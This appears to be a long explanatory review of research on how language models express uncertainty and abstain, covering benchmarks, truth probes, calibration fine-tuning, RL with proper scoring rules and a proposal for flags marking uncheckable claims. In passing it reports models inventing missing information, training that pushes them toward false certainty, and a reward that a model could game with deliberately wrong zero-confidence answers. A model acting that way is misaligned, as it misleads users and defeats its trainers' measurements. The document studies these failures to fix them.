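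For *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues paid online workers to write 3,437 questions without definite answers and to explain why nobody could answer them. They matched these with 3,447 answerable questions to form a dataset called Known-Unknown Questions. GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on the test portion, about the same as on SelfAware, but this result is less impressive because a model that expressed uncertainty every time would score about 67 per cent with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

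Both tests are now mostly of historical interest. The broader *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A response counts as abstaining if it declines to answer, adds a caveat or points out what is unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that the only type of question they handled well was the type with unknown answers. On one small set of these, recall was almost perfect. Models did much worse with false assumptions, missing information and subjective questions, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

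The good result is of limited use for grounding flags. A model can recognise both "What is dark matter made of?" and "Why does anything exist?" as open questions without distinguishing speculation from claims that can't be checked. The subjective questions include moral dilemmas, and a firm answer to one can be reasonable if it is flagged.

Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24 per cent on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer. Their written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did, so the answers left out some of the useful signal.

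More recent work has trained models to abstain, but the reported scores can overstate how well they do it. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.2 per cent of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. For SelfAware, both this paper and *Abstain-R1* (2026) report only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, so a program that refused every question would score 100 per cent.

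*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. Since 45 per cent of them are unanswerable and the rest are not, indiscriminate refusals would lower the result. The model abstains with a fixed "I don't know", whatever the reason, so it would respond in the same way to a question about why anything exists and to an AbstentionBench example in which an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog without mentioning the dog's weight.

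High scores on any of these tests may also come from superficial features of the questions. Aggarwal found an extreme case in a test of predictions about cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather. Every unpredictable question contained the word "will", and none of the answerable ones did, so a program that declined any question containing "will" would have scored perfectly without any information about what people can predict. SelfAware may have a milder version of this problem. Its unanswerable questions come from internet users and its answerable ones from trivia and reading tests, and choosing questions with similar meanings doesn't remove differences in style.

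### What models do when asked directly

Even if a model can judge whether something is knowable, it may not use that judgement in an ordinary answer. When given no market data, the 12 models Aggarwal tested predicted the direction of share prices in 6.5 per cent of cases and otherwise declined or asked to search the web. When given a full panel of indicators, they made a prediction in 54 per cent of cases. But when told to classify the question first, they labelled it inherently unpredictable 90 per cent of the time, and then almost never made a prediction.

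In a related experiment, the panel's appearance affected whether models made predictions more than its contents did. Models made predictions in 37.6 per cent of cases with a real panel and 36.8 per cent with one whose numbers all came from another date. These are averages across models that varied widely, from some that never made a prediction to others that nearly always did. Grounding flags could have the same problem. A model might fail to flag a claim about other universes when the claim follows a page of equations.

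Judgements of single statements seem even clearer. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked four models seven times whether each statement was true, false or unknown, and used the most common answer. GPT-4 chose "unknown" for all 110 statements that the researchers classed as non-verifiable, and GPT-4o did so for 109. Both models classified all 30 true statements correctly, and at least 28 of the 30 false ones.

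However, the non-verifiable statements were sentences such as "their boss owns a blue car", which anyone who knew whose boss it was could check. The models had correctly detected missing context, which is a different skill from detecting that no observation could settle a claim. They also had only three options, "true", "false" and "unknown", and none of these would show whether a model had classified a claim such as "time is an illusion" as checkable.

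Fact-checkers often ask models whether a claim is verifiable, but their definitions of "unverifiable" combine several problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) gives "Vanilla is the best flavor" and the unfinished sentence "The new policy, which took effect on..." as examples of unverifiable claims. Liu and Wang's prompt rejects a claim about "the war" if it doesn't specify which war. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a claim counts as unverifiable if it is cut off or if the reader needs to watch a video to understand it. GPT-3.5 labelled so many verifiable claims as unverifiable that the researchers had GPT-4 recheck them. Supplying the missing text or video would solve most of these problems, but it wouldn't make the claim about vanilla checkable.

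A better prompt would ask the model to describe an observation that would count for or against the claim, as annotators do. A person or another model could then judge whether the observation bears on the claim. For "time is an illusion", a model might suggest scanning people's brains while they estimate how long a sound lasts. That would test a claim about the perception of time rather than the original one, a mistake that a reader couldn't see from the label "checkable" alone.

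### Probes for true, false and neither

The model's internal activity may contain information that its answers leave out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models that failed to abstain from answering unsolvable problems still had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable. To find such signs, researchers use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something from a model's activity. Its input is the long list of numbers that each of the model's layers produces for every token.

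Many earlier probes could only classify statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, "neither", for statements where

support for the statement < ζ and support for its denial < ξ.

"Support" means support from what the model has learned, and ζ and ξ are thresholds. They trained the probe as follows:

1. They ran labelled sentences such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" through a model and recorded the numbers for every token at one layer.
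2. For each class, they fitted a boundary between sentences in that class and all the others. At this stage, the program assumed only that at least one token in a sentence of that class carried the signal, without knowing which.
3. They used this first boundary to score the tokens. A token became an example of the class only if it scored highly and belonged to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". The words "The city of Riga is in" can't yet be true or false.
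4. They fitted a new boundary to the individual tokens. It gives each token the score θ · h + β, where h is the token's list of numbers, θ is a list of weights and β is a constant.
5. They combined the scores for the three classes into probabilities that add up to 1.
6. They used separate sentences to decide when a prediction was reliable enough. The probe produces a set of labels that contains the right one at least 90 per cent of the time on average. If the set is empty or has more than one label, the probe gives no prediction.

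The 22,655 statements cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half are negated, as in "is not located in". For the "neither" class, a program invented names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, producing statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The researchers then removed any invented names that turned out to exist.

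They tested the method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on a scale where 1 means every prediction is right and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. In this comparison, the probe had to label every statement.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
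| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe works well on the subject it was trained on and far better than chance on the others. The drop from 0.96 to about 0.63 suggests that the probe trained on cities partly learned something specific to geography. The scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best-performing layer for each combination.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also changed the models' activity along the direction that the probe associated with truth. At the stronger of two settings, this affected the probability of the correct words differently from that of random words in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The models therefore seem to use something related to this direction when they produce text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test the "neither" direction this way, so the models may not use that information even though a probe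 can read it.

### Does "neither" mean uncheckable?

By this definition, "neither" covers any statement for which the model has too little support either way. That includes checkable statements, such as those about the date of the village railway or, if the thresholds are above 50 per cent, a covered coin. Claims about the invented city are also easy to check, since an atlas shows that there is no Staakess. "Cruelty is wrong", however, may have so much support in the training text that the probe labels it "true". The definition therefore sorts statements by the columns of the table on confidence rather than by its rows.

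The probe may also respond to unfamiliar names. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's behaviour on non-existent concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones, which suggests that models treat invented and obscure concepts similarly. *Purging the Gray Zone* found that models have more trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge on familiar topics. A probe trained on names like Staakess has therefore had few examples of the hardest cases, which involve familiar words such as "time" and "cruelty". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown or ambiguous facts.

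A model may instead be responding to how people usually write about a topic, which could explain every signal described so far. Writers often say that nobody knows whether there is life elsewhere in the universe, so a model can learn to say it too, without any separate information about telescopes or evidence. This often gives the right result, because writers tend to hedge where evidence is weak. It fails where writers' confidence doesn't match the evidence, for example when popular science books describe other universes as a discovery, or when people state moral principles without qualification.

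The table shows which claims a probe would mark as uncheckable under each explanation, assuming that the model consistently asserts the last two.

| Claim | If it detects weak support | If it detects topics people hedge | If it detects uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | No | No | No |
| The railway reached the village in 1887 | Yes | No | No |
| McTaggart published *The Unreality of Time* in 1908 | No | Yes | No |
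| Time is an illusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cruelty is wrong | No | No | Yes |

Researchers could build several hundred claims of each kind and train a probe on some topics while keeping others for testing. The best items would be *matched pairs* of claims that differ only in whether anyone can check them. "McTaggart argued that time is unreal" and "McTaggart was right that time is unreal" share nearly all their words, but only the first can be checked. Researchers should also run a simple word-counting program on the same test. If it does as well as the probe, the result is no evidence that the model's activity contains anything beyond vocabulary.

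Teaching a model new facts would show whether a probe detects weak support or checkability. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the usual categories of unanswerable question are the same for every model, but a particular model may also fail to answer because of its own limits. Researchers could therefore fine-tune a model on the railway date and run the probe again. A signal of weak support should fade once the model has learned the date, while a signal of checkability should stay the same because the county archive hasn't changed.

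If a probe passed these tests, researchers could change the model's activations along the probe's direction. If the model uses this information, it should then add or drop grounding flags while its hedges stay the same. If hedges such as "probably" changed with the flags, the direction would still partly represent confidence.

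## Fine-tuning a model on flagged text

The most direct way to teach a model to flag its claims is to fine-tune it on thousands of answers that contain flags. The model doesn't need an internal signal of checkability, because people or software can add the flags to the training text. Researchers have used this method to train models to express confidence in words and to explain why a question has no answer. Much of their procedure would also work for flagging whether claims can be checked empirically, but the labels would have to come from a different source.

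### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge according to their own consistency. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question ten times. The software picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the ten answers are a fair sample of what the model might write.
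2. Software splits each answer into assertions. Eikema and colleagues skipped this step, because at least 98 per cent of their answers contained only one.
3. A small program estimates the model's confidence in each assertion by sampling consistency, using the other nine answers.
4. A fixed table converts the confidence into a hedge.
5. Another language model weaves the hedge into the assertion, or a template appends it as a separate sentence.
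6. The developers fine-tune the original model on the questions and the hedged answers.

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely |
| 0.90 to 1 | Certain |

The ranges follow a 2022 review of studies on how people interpret such phrases. A fixed table gives each hedge one meaning, which models don't seem to learn just by getting larger. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that larger models used hedges more consistently across tasks but were no better at using them to distinguish levels of confidence.

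Suppose a model is asked who directed an obscure film, and six of its ten answers name Anna, three name Boris and one names Clara. Each answer that names Anna agrees with five of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.56 and its hedge is "likely". Each answer that names Boris gets 0.22 and "unlikely", and the one that names Clara gets 0 and "impossible". These hedges can be assigned without knowing who directed the film. Eikema and colleagues used 5,654 questions from PopQA. On one graphics chip, preparing the training text took 15 hours and fine-tuning a model took two and a half hours.

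### Why the answers stay nearly the same

In the example, the training text still names Anna six times, Boris three times and Clara once. A model that learns to reproduce it will name each about as often as before. If the developers had kept only the most common answer, the model would have learned to name Anna every time, and "likely" would no longer have matched its behaviour.

The general argument needs only two functions. Let Y be an answer drawn from the model, f(Y) the same answer with its hedge, and n the function that strips an answer down to its content. Adding a hedge doesn't change who directed the film, so n(f(Y)) = n(Y), and therefore

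P(n(f(Y)) = a) = P(n(Y) = a) for every possible content a.

This equality holds for the training text, provided that the rewriting model adds the hedge without altering the content. The fine-tuned model only approximates that text, so Eikema and colleagues also measured the change. For each question they took 20 answers from the model before training and 20 from the model after it, grouped them by meaning, and compared the shares using the *total variation distance*,

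distance = ½ × Σ |share before − share after|,

which is 0 for identical shares and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. The distances were only slightly larger than those between two batches of answers from the untrained model.

### How well the hedges worked

The table shows the cMFG scores on PopQA questions that were not in the training text.

| Model | Original | Asked to hedge | Trained, hedge appended | Trained, hedge woven in |
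|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The open model OLMo2 13B also improved on two question sets it had not trained on, from 0.53 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.53 to 0.77 on TriviaQA. In May 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* put the typical score of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

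OLMo2 13B used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54 per cent of its PopQA answers and "possible" in only 7 per cent, so it did not get its score of 0.78 by calling everything a toss-up, though doing so would have scored 0.75. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gives a number instead of a hedge, which scored 0.81. Its numbers were mostly between 0.1 and 0.55 and never above 0.8, so it may have scored higher partly because cMFG favours the middle of the scale.

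The low end of the hedge table produces strange answers. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model could reply that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had. A reader would take this as a denial, but it only means that the model's guesses were spread over many names. "I don't know, but one guess is Roger Michell" would be clearer. The exact words seem easy to change, since a table that ran from "highly improbable" to "definite" scored 0.80. However, the developers gave the judge model examples from whichever table they had trained on, so the scores show that the models learned the table but not whether readers would understand the answers.

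Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points for OLMo2 13B, depending on the question set and the style of hedge. With woven-in hedges, it fell from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent on PopQA and from 44.7 to 41.4 per cent on Natural Questions. The scoring is lenient, because an answer counts as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, even after "it is impossible that".

A later test was less favourable. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two other models and ten datasets in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, using a refined version of cMFG. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.66 with no loss of accuracy. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but its accuracy dropped from 55 to 38 per cent. They also found that the trained models still hedged poorly when their confidence was low and repeated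 the same phrases in long answers. Liu and colleagues were comparing the method with their own and may have tuned it less carefully, but the 17-point loss is large enough that developers should check accuracy for every model they train.

### Woven in or appended

For all three models, hedges worked better inside the sentence than after it. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven-in hedges read more naturally and are therefore easier for a model to learn, though they didn't test this. Of the appended version's 932 PopQA answers, 196 had a faithfulness score below 0.5, compared with 50 for the woven version. Nearly three quarters of those 196 ended with "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible", so the model had attached the strongest doubts to answers it gave fairly consistently.

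Putting a grounding flag inside the sentence also shows which claim it covers. PopQA answers contain one claim each, so a reader can tell what an appended hedge refers to. But if "No observation could settle this" follows "The universe had a beginning, and before it there was no time", the reader can't tell whether the flag covers the beginning, the absence of time or both.

### Markers for single claims in SYNTH

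Markers can also be part of a model's training text from the start. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its creators trained several models on SYNTH alone. Many SYNTH items include a *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before its answer. These traces use a shorthand with symbols that mark individual claims on a scale from certain to uncertain.

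A leading language model wrote the first traces, and the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model to produce more in the same style. For each question, they gave the smaller model the Wikipedia paragraph the question was based on and a related paragraph, and it wrote the trace, the symbols and the answer. The symbols therefore record a model's judgement based on both paragraphs, rather than measured consistency. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these, the trained models would have learned to answer every question confidently.

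To test the markers, the researchers asked each trained model what it knew about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles. Another model split the answers into claims and checked each one against the subject's article. The researchers then grouped the answers by whether certainty or uncertainty symbols were more common in the trace.

| Model size (parameters) | Share of facts supported, confident traces | Share of facts supported, uncertain traces |
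|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, of which 1 billion are active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The markers predicted precision in the model with 350 million parameters and in both larger ones, but not in the smallest. The gap in precision did not grow steadily with model size. The three larger models also stated 15 to 20 per cent fewer facts after an uncertain trace. The smallest model stated slightly fewer, 10.6 on average instead of 11.7, but those facts were no more reliable.

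This is good evidence that fairly small models can learn to use such symbols from text alone, which is encouraging for structured tags. It is weaker evidence about single claims, because the researchers compared whole traces and did not check whether the claims marked as uncertain were the ones that failed. A claim that the article doesn't mention also appears to count against the model as much as one that the article contradicts, so some of the gap may come from claims that nobody checked against other sources.

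### Explaining why a question has no answer

An earlier method taught models to give a reason instead of a degree of doubt. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) worked with four kinds of question: incomplete, ambiguous, about the future, and based on a false assumption. They wrote only five pairs of questions for each kind. In one pair, "What fruit can be found at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?" has an answer, while "What animal can be found at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?" falsely assumes that there is an animal there.

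With these pairs as examples, the model rewrote 5,568 answerable questions into unanswerable ones. It then wrote a reply to each, given the original question and an instruction that named the problem, such as one to point out what was incorrect. This makes the explanation much easier to write than it would be from the unanswerable question alone. The model also scored how far each new question and reply differed from the original pair, and the researchers discarded those that had changed too little. They chose this filter because a model can detect a difference in meaning between two texts even when it can't determine whether a question has an answer. After fine-tuning, the improved model generated a new set of examples, and the researchers ran three such rounds.

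The models became better at detecting unanswerable questions. On one test, the average F1 score of LLaMA 2 7B rose from 0.43 to 0.63, and that of Vicuna 7B from 0.55 to 0.68. Identifying which of the four problems a question had was harder. Vicuna's score rose from 0.08 to 0.44 and LLaMA 2's from 0.31 to 0.40, but both models still often chose the wrong problem. People who rated Vicuna's replies found them more honest and helpful than before, but rated its replies to ambiguous questions low on helpfulness.

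A model that detects a problem but misidentifies it would be a poor source of grounding flags, because a flag is mainly useful for describing what is missing. These two models are very old, and newer ones would probably do better. The paired questions are the part worth keeping, but the four kinds of question leave out questions that can't be settled empirically, which matter most here. Questions about the future will have an answer one day, and the other three kinds need only better wording.

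### Rewriting after the answer

Instead of training the model that answers, developers can have another model edit its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. Software groups the answers by meaning, picks one from the largest group and estimates the model's confidence in it.
2. A formula corrects the estimate for the model's usual overconfidence or underconfidence.
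3. The software looks up the five hedges that come closest to the corrected confidence, in a list that also records how much readers are likely to differ over each one.
4. An editing model rewrites the answer with the help of these hedges.

The formula in the second step is

corrected confidence = σ(w × log(c / (1 − c)) + b),

where c is the original estimate, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the software chooses w and b to fit answers already marked right or wrong. If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.9, the correction will bring 0.9 down towards 0.6.

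When confidence came from repeated answers and the software fitted the formula on questions from the same set, rewriting reduced calibration error by 45 to 59 per cent on three question sets. Yeh and colleagues also report a gain of up to 66 per cent in "faithfulness", but they use the word differently from Eikema and colleagues. Yeh's group measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, so the measure concerns the facts rather than the model's own confidence.

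Liu and colleagues train a model to give each sentence a confidence score, and a second model rewrites the scores as hedges that suit the audience. For Llama 3.1 8B, the refined cMFG was 0.84 with the scores and 0.82 after rewriting. People preferred the resulting wording to that of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95 per cent of comparisons.

Rewriting lets developers change the style of hedges without retraining the answering model. But Yeh and colleagues' method needs 20 answers and an extra editing step every time a user asks a question, while Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needs them only when preparing the training text. Developers also can't fit the correction formula to uncheckable claims, because those claims have no agreed right answers. An editing model could still add grounding flags if a separate program supplied the levels, but that program would need labelled examples too.

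### A proposed recipe for grounding flags

No published study appears to have trained a model to flag grounding levels directly. The closest is *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to label whether each sentence it writes quotes, compresses or draws an inference from a set of documents. It found that models handle quotation well but struggle with inference. Like other source labels, these labels don't show whether a claim can be checked.

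The recipe below is therefore an untested proposal. It keeps the outline of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning but changes most of the steps.

| Step | Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Proposal for grounding flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Ten short answers to a factual question | Several longer answers that mix grounding levels |
| Split | Can be skipped for short answers | Essential |
| Label | Consistency with the other answers | Level and reason, from annotators |
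| Choose wording | One phrase for each range of confidence | A phrase based on the annotators' reason, only where readers need it |
| Rewrite | Add the hedge | Add the flag, and leave the claim and any hedges alone |

The labelling step makes the proposal far more work than Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which needs no outside information because it estimates the model's confidence from the model's own answers. The grounding level can't be estimated that way, so somebody has to judge each claim.

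For example, suppose that a model answers a question about the origin of the universe with the four-sentence cosmology passage. The training item would pair that question with this version:

> The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of 2.725 kelvin and is almost the same in every direction. Judging by the pattern of its tiny variations, this is because the early universe expanded enormously fast in a burst called inflation, though nobody has tested physics at the energies involved. Inflation also created countless other universes, though this is speculation based on some versions of the theory, and astronomers have found no trace of one. All this exists because nothingness is unstable, but that is a philosophical position no observation could support or refute.

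The rewritten passage keeps every claim in the original and adds no hedges such as "probably". Developers who also want hedges can calculate them from repeated answers and add them separately. Where informed annotators disagree, as they may about inflation, the training text can include one version for each label.

A model trained only on items like this could learn to flag cosmology and philosophy instead of grounding levels. The training text therefore needs counterexamples, in which the correct flag differs from the one that the topic or the model's confidence would suggest.

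| Claim in the training text | Correct flag | Habit it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| George Ellis and Joe Silk criticised the idea of other universes in 2014 | None | Flagging every mention of other universes |
| Philosophers disagree about why anything exists | None | Flagging philosophical vocabulary |
| In the novel, a physicist visits another universe | None | Ignoring the context |
| The first person to bake bread was left-handed | Speculation | Leaving everyday topics unflagged |
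| Other universes exist (after a page of equations) | Speculation | Dropping the flag when the text looks technical |
| Cruelty is wrong | Beyond checking, with firm wording | Flagging only what the model doubts |
| The railway reached the village in 1887 | None, though a hedge may fit | Treating doubt as a lack of grounding |

A model could write many of these counterexamples itself, the way Deng and colleagues produced thousands of questions from 20 pairs. Given "McTaggart argued that time is unreal", it would write "time is unreal". Annotators would then check the labels. If a simple word-counting program can predict the flags in the training text, the text needs more counterexamples.

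Most of the training text should contain no flags. Eikema and colleagues balanced their examples across levels of confidence so that the model would see every hedge often enough. But balancing the four grounding levels in the same way would make uncheckable claims look far more common than they are in ordinary answers, and the model might flag too many claims.

The proof that training leaves the answers unchanged doesn't fully apply here either. "Likely" adds nothing to the content of an answer, but "astronomers have found no trace of one" is a new claim, so n(f(Y)) no longer equals n(Y). A model that has never learned about the search for other universes would be trained to report its result anyway, and might learn to cite any evidence that sounds plausible. To reduce this risk, developers could first ask the model what evidence bears on each claim, and write the flag from facts it already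 gives correctly. If it gives none, the flag could just say "this is speculation", which is less informative but doesn't train the model to invent evidence.

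## Rewarding flags when some claims have no known answer

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate flagged answers but does not score the answers the model writes itself. Reinforcement learning does score them, so it can correct habits that the examples did not cover. Researchers already use it to train models to state their confidence honestly. Most of their rewards compare the stated confidence with whether the claim turned out to be true, so they cannot be computed for claims that no observation could settle.

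### Why honest probabilities earn most

The usual reward for training a model to reason is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess scores the same as a well-supported answer, and "I don't know" scores the same as an error, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

A *scoring rule* turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best score on average. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, has this property. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

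p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Stating a different confidence doesn't change the last term. The term before it is zero only when q = p, so the penalty is lowest when the model states its confidence honestly.

Other sensible-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 0.7 and only 0.30 by stating 1, so training would push it towards false certainty. With the squared gap, it loses 0.21 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.30 by stating 1.

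The Brier score alone has a different weakness. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the usual point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its confidence honestly earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

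The combination doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. It fails with the logarithmic score, for example, because that score's penalties have no limit. If that score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

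| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score made the model's stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. But on unfamiliar question sets, confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

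The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, which helped a little. Without that analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correct answers to write the same analysis reduced its error by little, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Long answers with many claims

A single confidence figure can't describe an answer that contains twenty claims. Liu and Wang train models to attach a figure to each claim. They first tried to reward correctness and calibration together. Like Damani and colleagues, they used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group average.

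The model trained with the combined reward gave about 95 per cent of its claims a confidence above 0.9. Liu and Wang identify two causes. As training went on, most claims were correct, so high confidence on everything became safe. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so an answer can score higher because its facts are better, even if its confidence figures are worse.

They solved this by training in stages. To improve calibration, they took an answer with poor confidence figures and had another model correct the figures and the reasoning behind them, without changing the claims. They then trained the original model to prefer the corrected version, using *direct preference optimisation*. After this stage, correct claims had higher confidence than incorrect ones in 65 per cent of comparisons on the FactBench benchmark, compared with 62 per cent for the best version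 of the combined reward.

A final training stage made the model's claims more accurate without changing how it stated its confidence. Each claim earned 0.4 points if correct and lost 0.6 if incorrect, so adding a claim raised the expected score only if it was more than 60 per cent likely to be right. The finished system also leaves out claims with a confidence below 0.8. On FactBench, 84.4 per cent of its claims were correct, compared with 77.1 per cent for an earlier reinforcement learning method. On biographies, the figures were 65.9 and 47.1 per cent. Calibration was worse on biographies, though, with an error of 0.189 compared with 0.124 for the untrained model.

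Preference pairs would work well for training a model to use grounding flags. Developers could write two versions of an answer that make the same claims, one with the right flags and one with missing or misplaced flags. Training on these pairs would not reward the model for changing the subject or adding easy facts.

### Rewarding faithful confidence

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues released a method that rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to the consistency of its own answers. This reward doesn't require a known right answer. They call the method *reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback*, after metacognition, the psychologists' term for monitoring one's own thinking.

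The model first learns the format from 1,800 of its own answers, in which a measured confidence figure follows each sentence. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question 32 times and states a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence.
2. Another model compares each sentence with the repeated answers, and the software calculates its sampling consistency.
3. The software calculates a faithfulness reward for each answer. If c is the stated confidence in a sentence and g is the measured one, the reward is the average of 1 − (c − g)² over all sentences.
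4. The model sees its own answer and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its real confidence.
5. The software compares this prediction with the share of sentences in which c and g differ by less than 0.1. The accuracy of the prediction is Z = 1 − (prediction − actual share)².
6. If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group average, the software multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. It leaves below-average answers alone.

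Suppose an answer has four sentences, and the stated confidence is close to the measured one in three of them, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1 and the answer's excess counts double. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the excess counts 1.75 times. Among faithful answers, training therefore gives more weight to those whose faithfulness the model predicted more accurately. A poor prediction never makes a faithful answer count for less than it would without the multiplier.

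The model also gets smaller rewards for right answers, factual calibration and correct formatting. Faithfulness has a weight of 12 and right answers have a weight of 1, but in an early experiment without the reward for right answers, accuracy fell from 39 to 27 per cent.

The model also rates how well the wording of its own answers matches its confidence, and the researchers train it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. Training on only the high-rated questions left it overconfident where its consistency was low, while training on only the low-rated ones left it underconfident where its consistency was high.

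A rewriting model turns the numbers into words in a separate stage. It receives the answer, up to 20 suitable hedges for each sentence and a description of the audience. Liu and colleagues kept this stage separate because reinforcement learning tends to make a model reuse a few phrases, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalise repetition. The rewriting instructions forbid new factual content, so they allow "probably" but would rule out a flag such as "astronomers have found no trace of one". Flags about grounding would need different instructions and a source for the added facts.

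### Where the 63 per cent comes from

The table gives refined cMFG scores averaged over ten datasets. This metric covers only the range of confidence that a model shows. "Standard" training uses the same rewards and selected questions but leaves out the multiplier.

| Model | Untrained | Standard | Metacognitive feedback | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 9% |
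| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 9% |

Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63 per cent, but the largest gain comes from the one model that standard training made worse. After standard training, that model, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.75 on PopQA, which it had trained on, and only 0.20 on a task that involves spotting invented facts. Liu and colleagues also found that standard training often led models to produce gibberish after an unfinished formatting tag, which may partly explain the low score. For the other three models, the gain was about 9 per cent, which is still useful. The two smaller Qwen models also kept their accuracy, whereas standard training lowered it by 12 and 16 percentage points.

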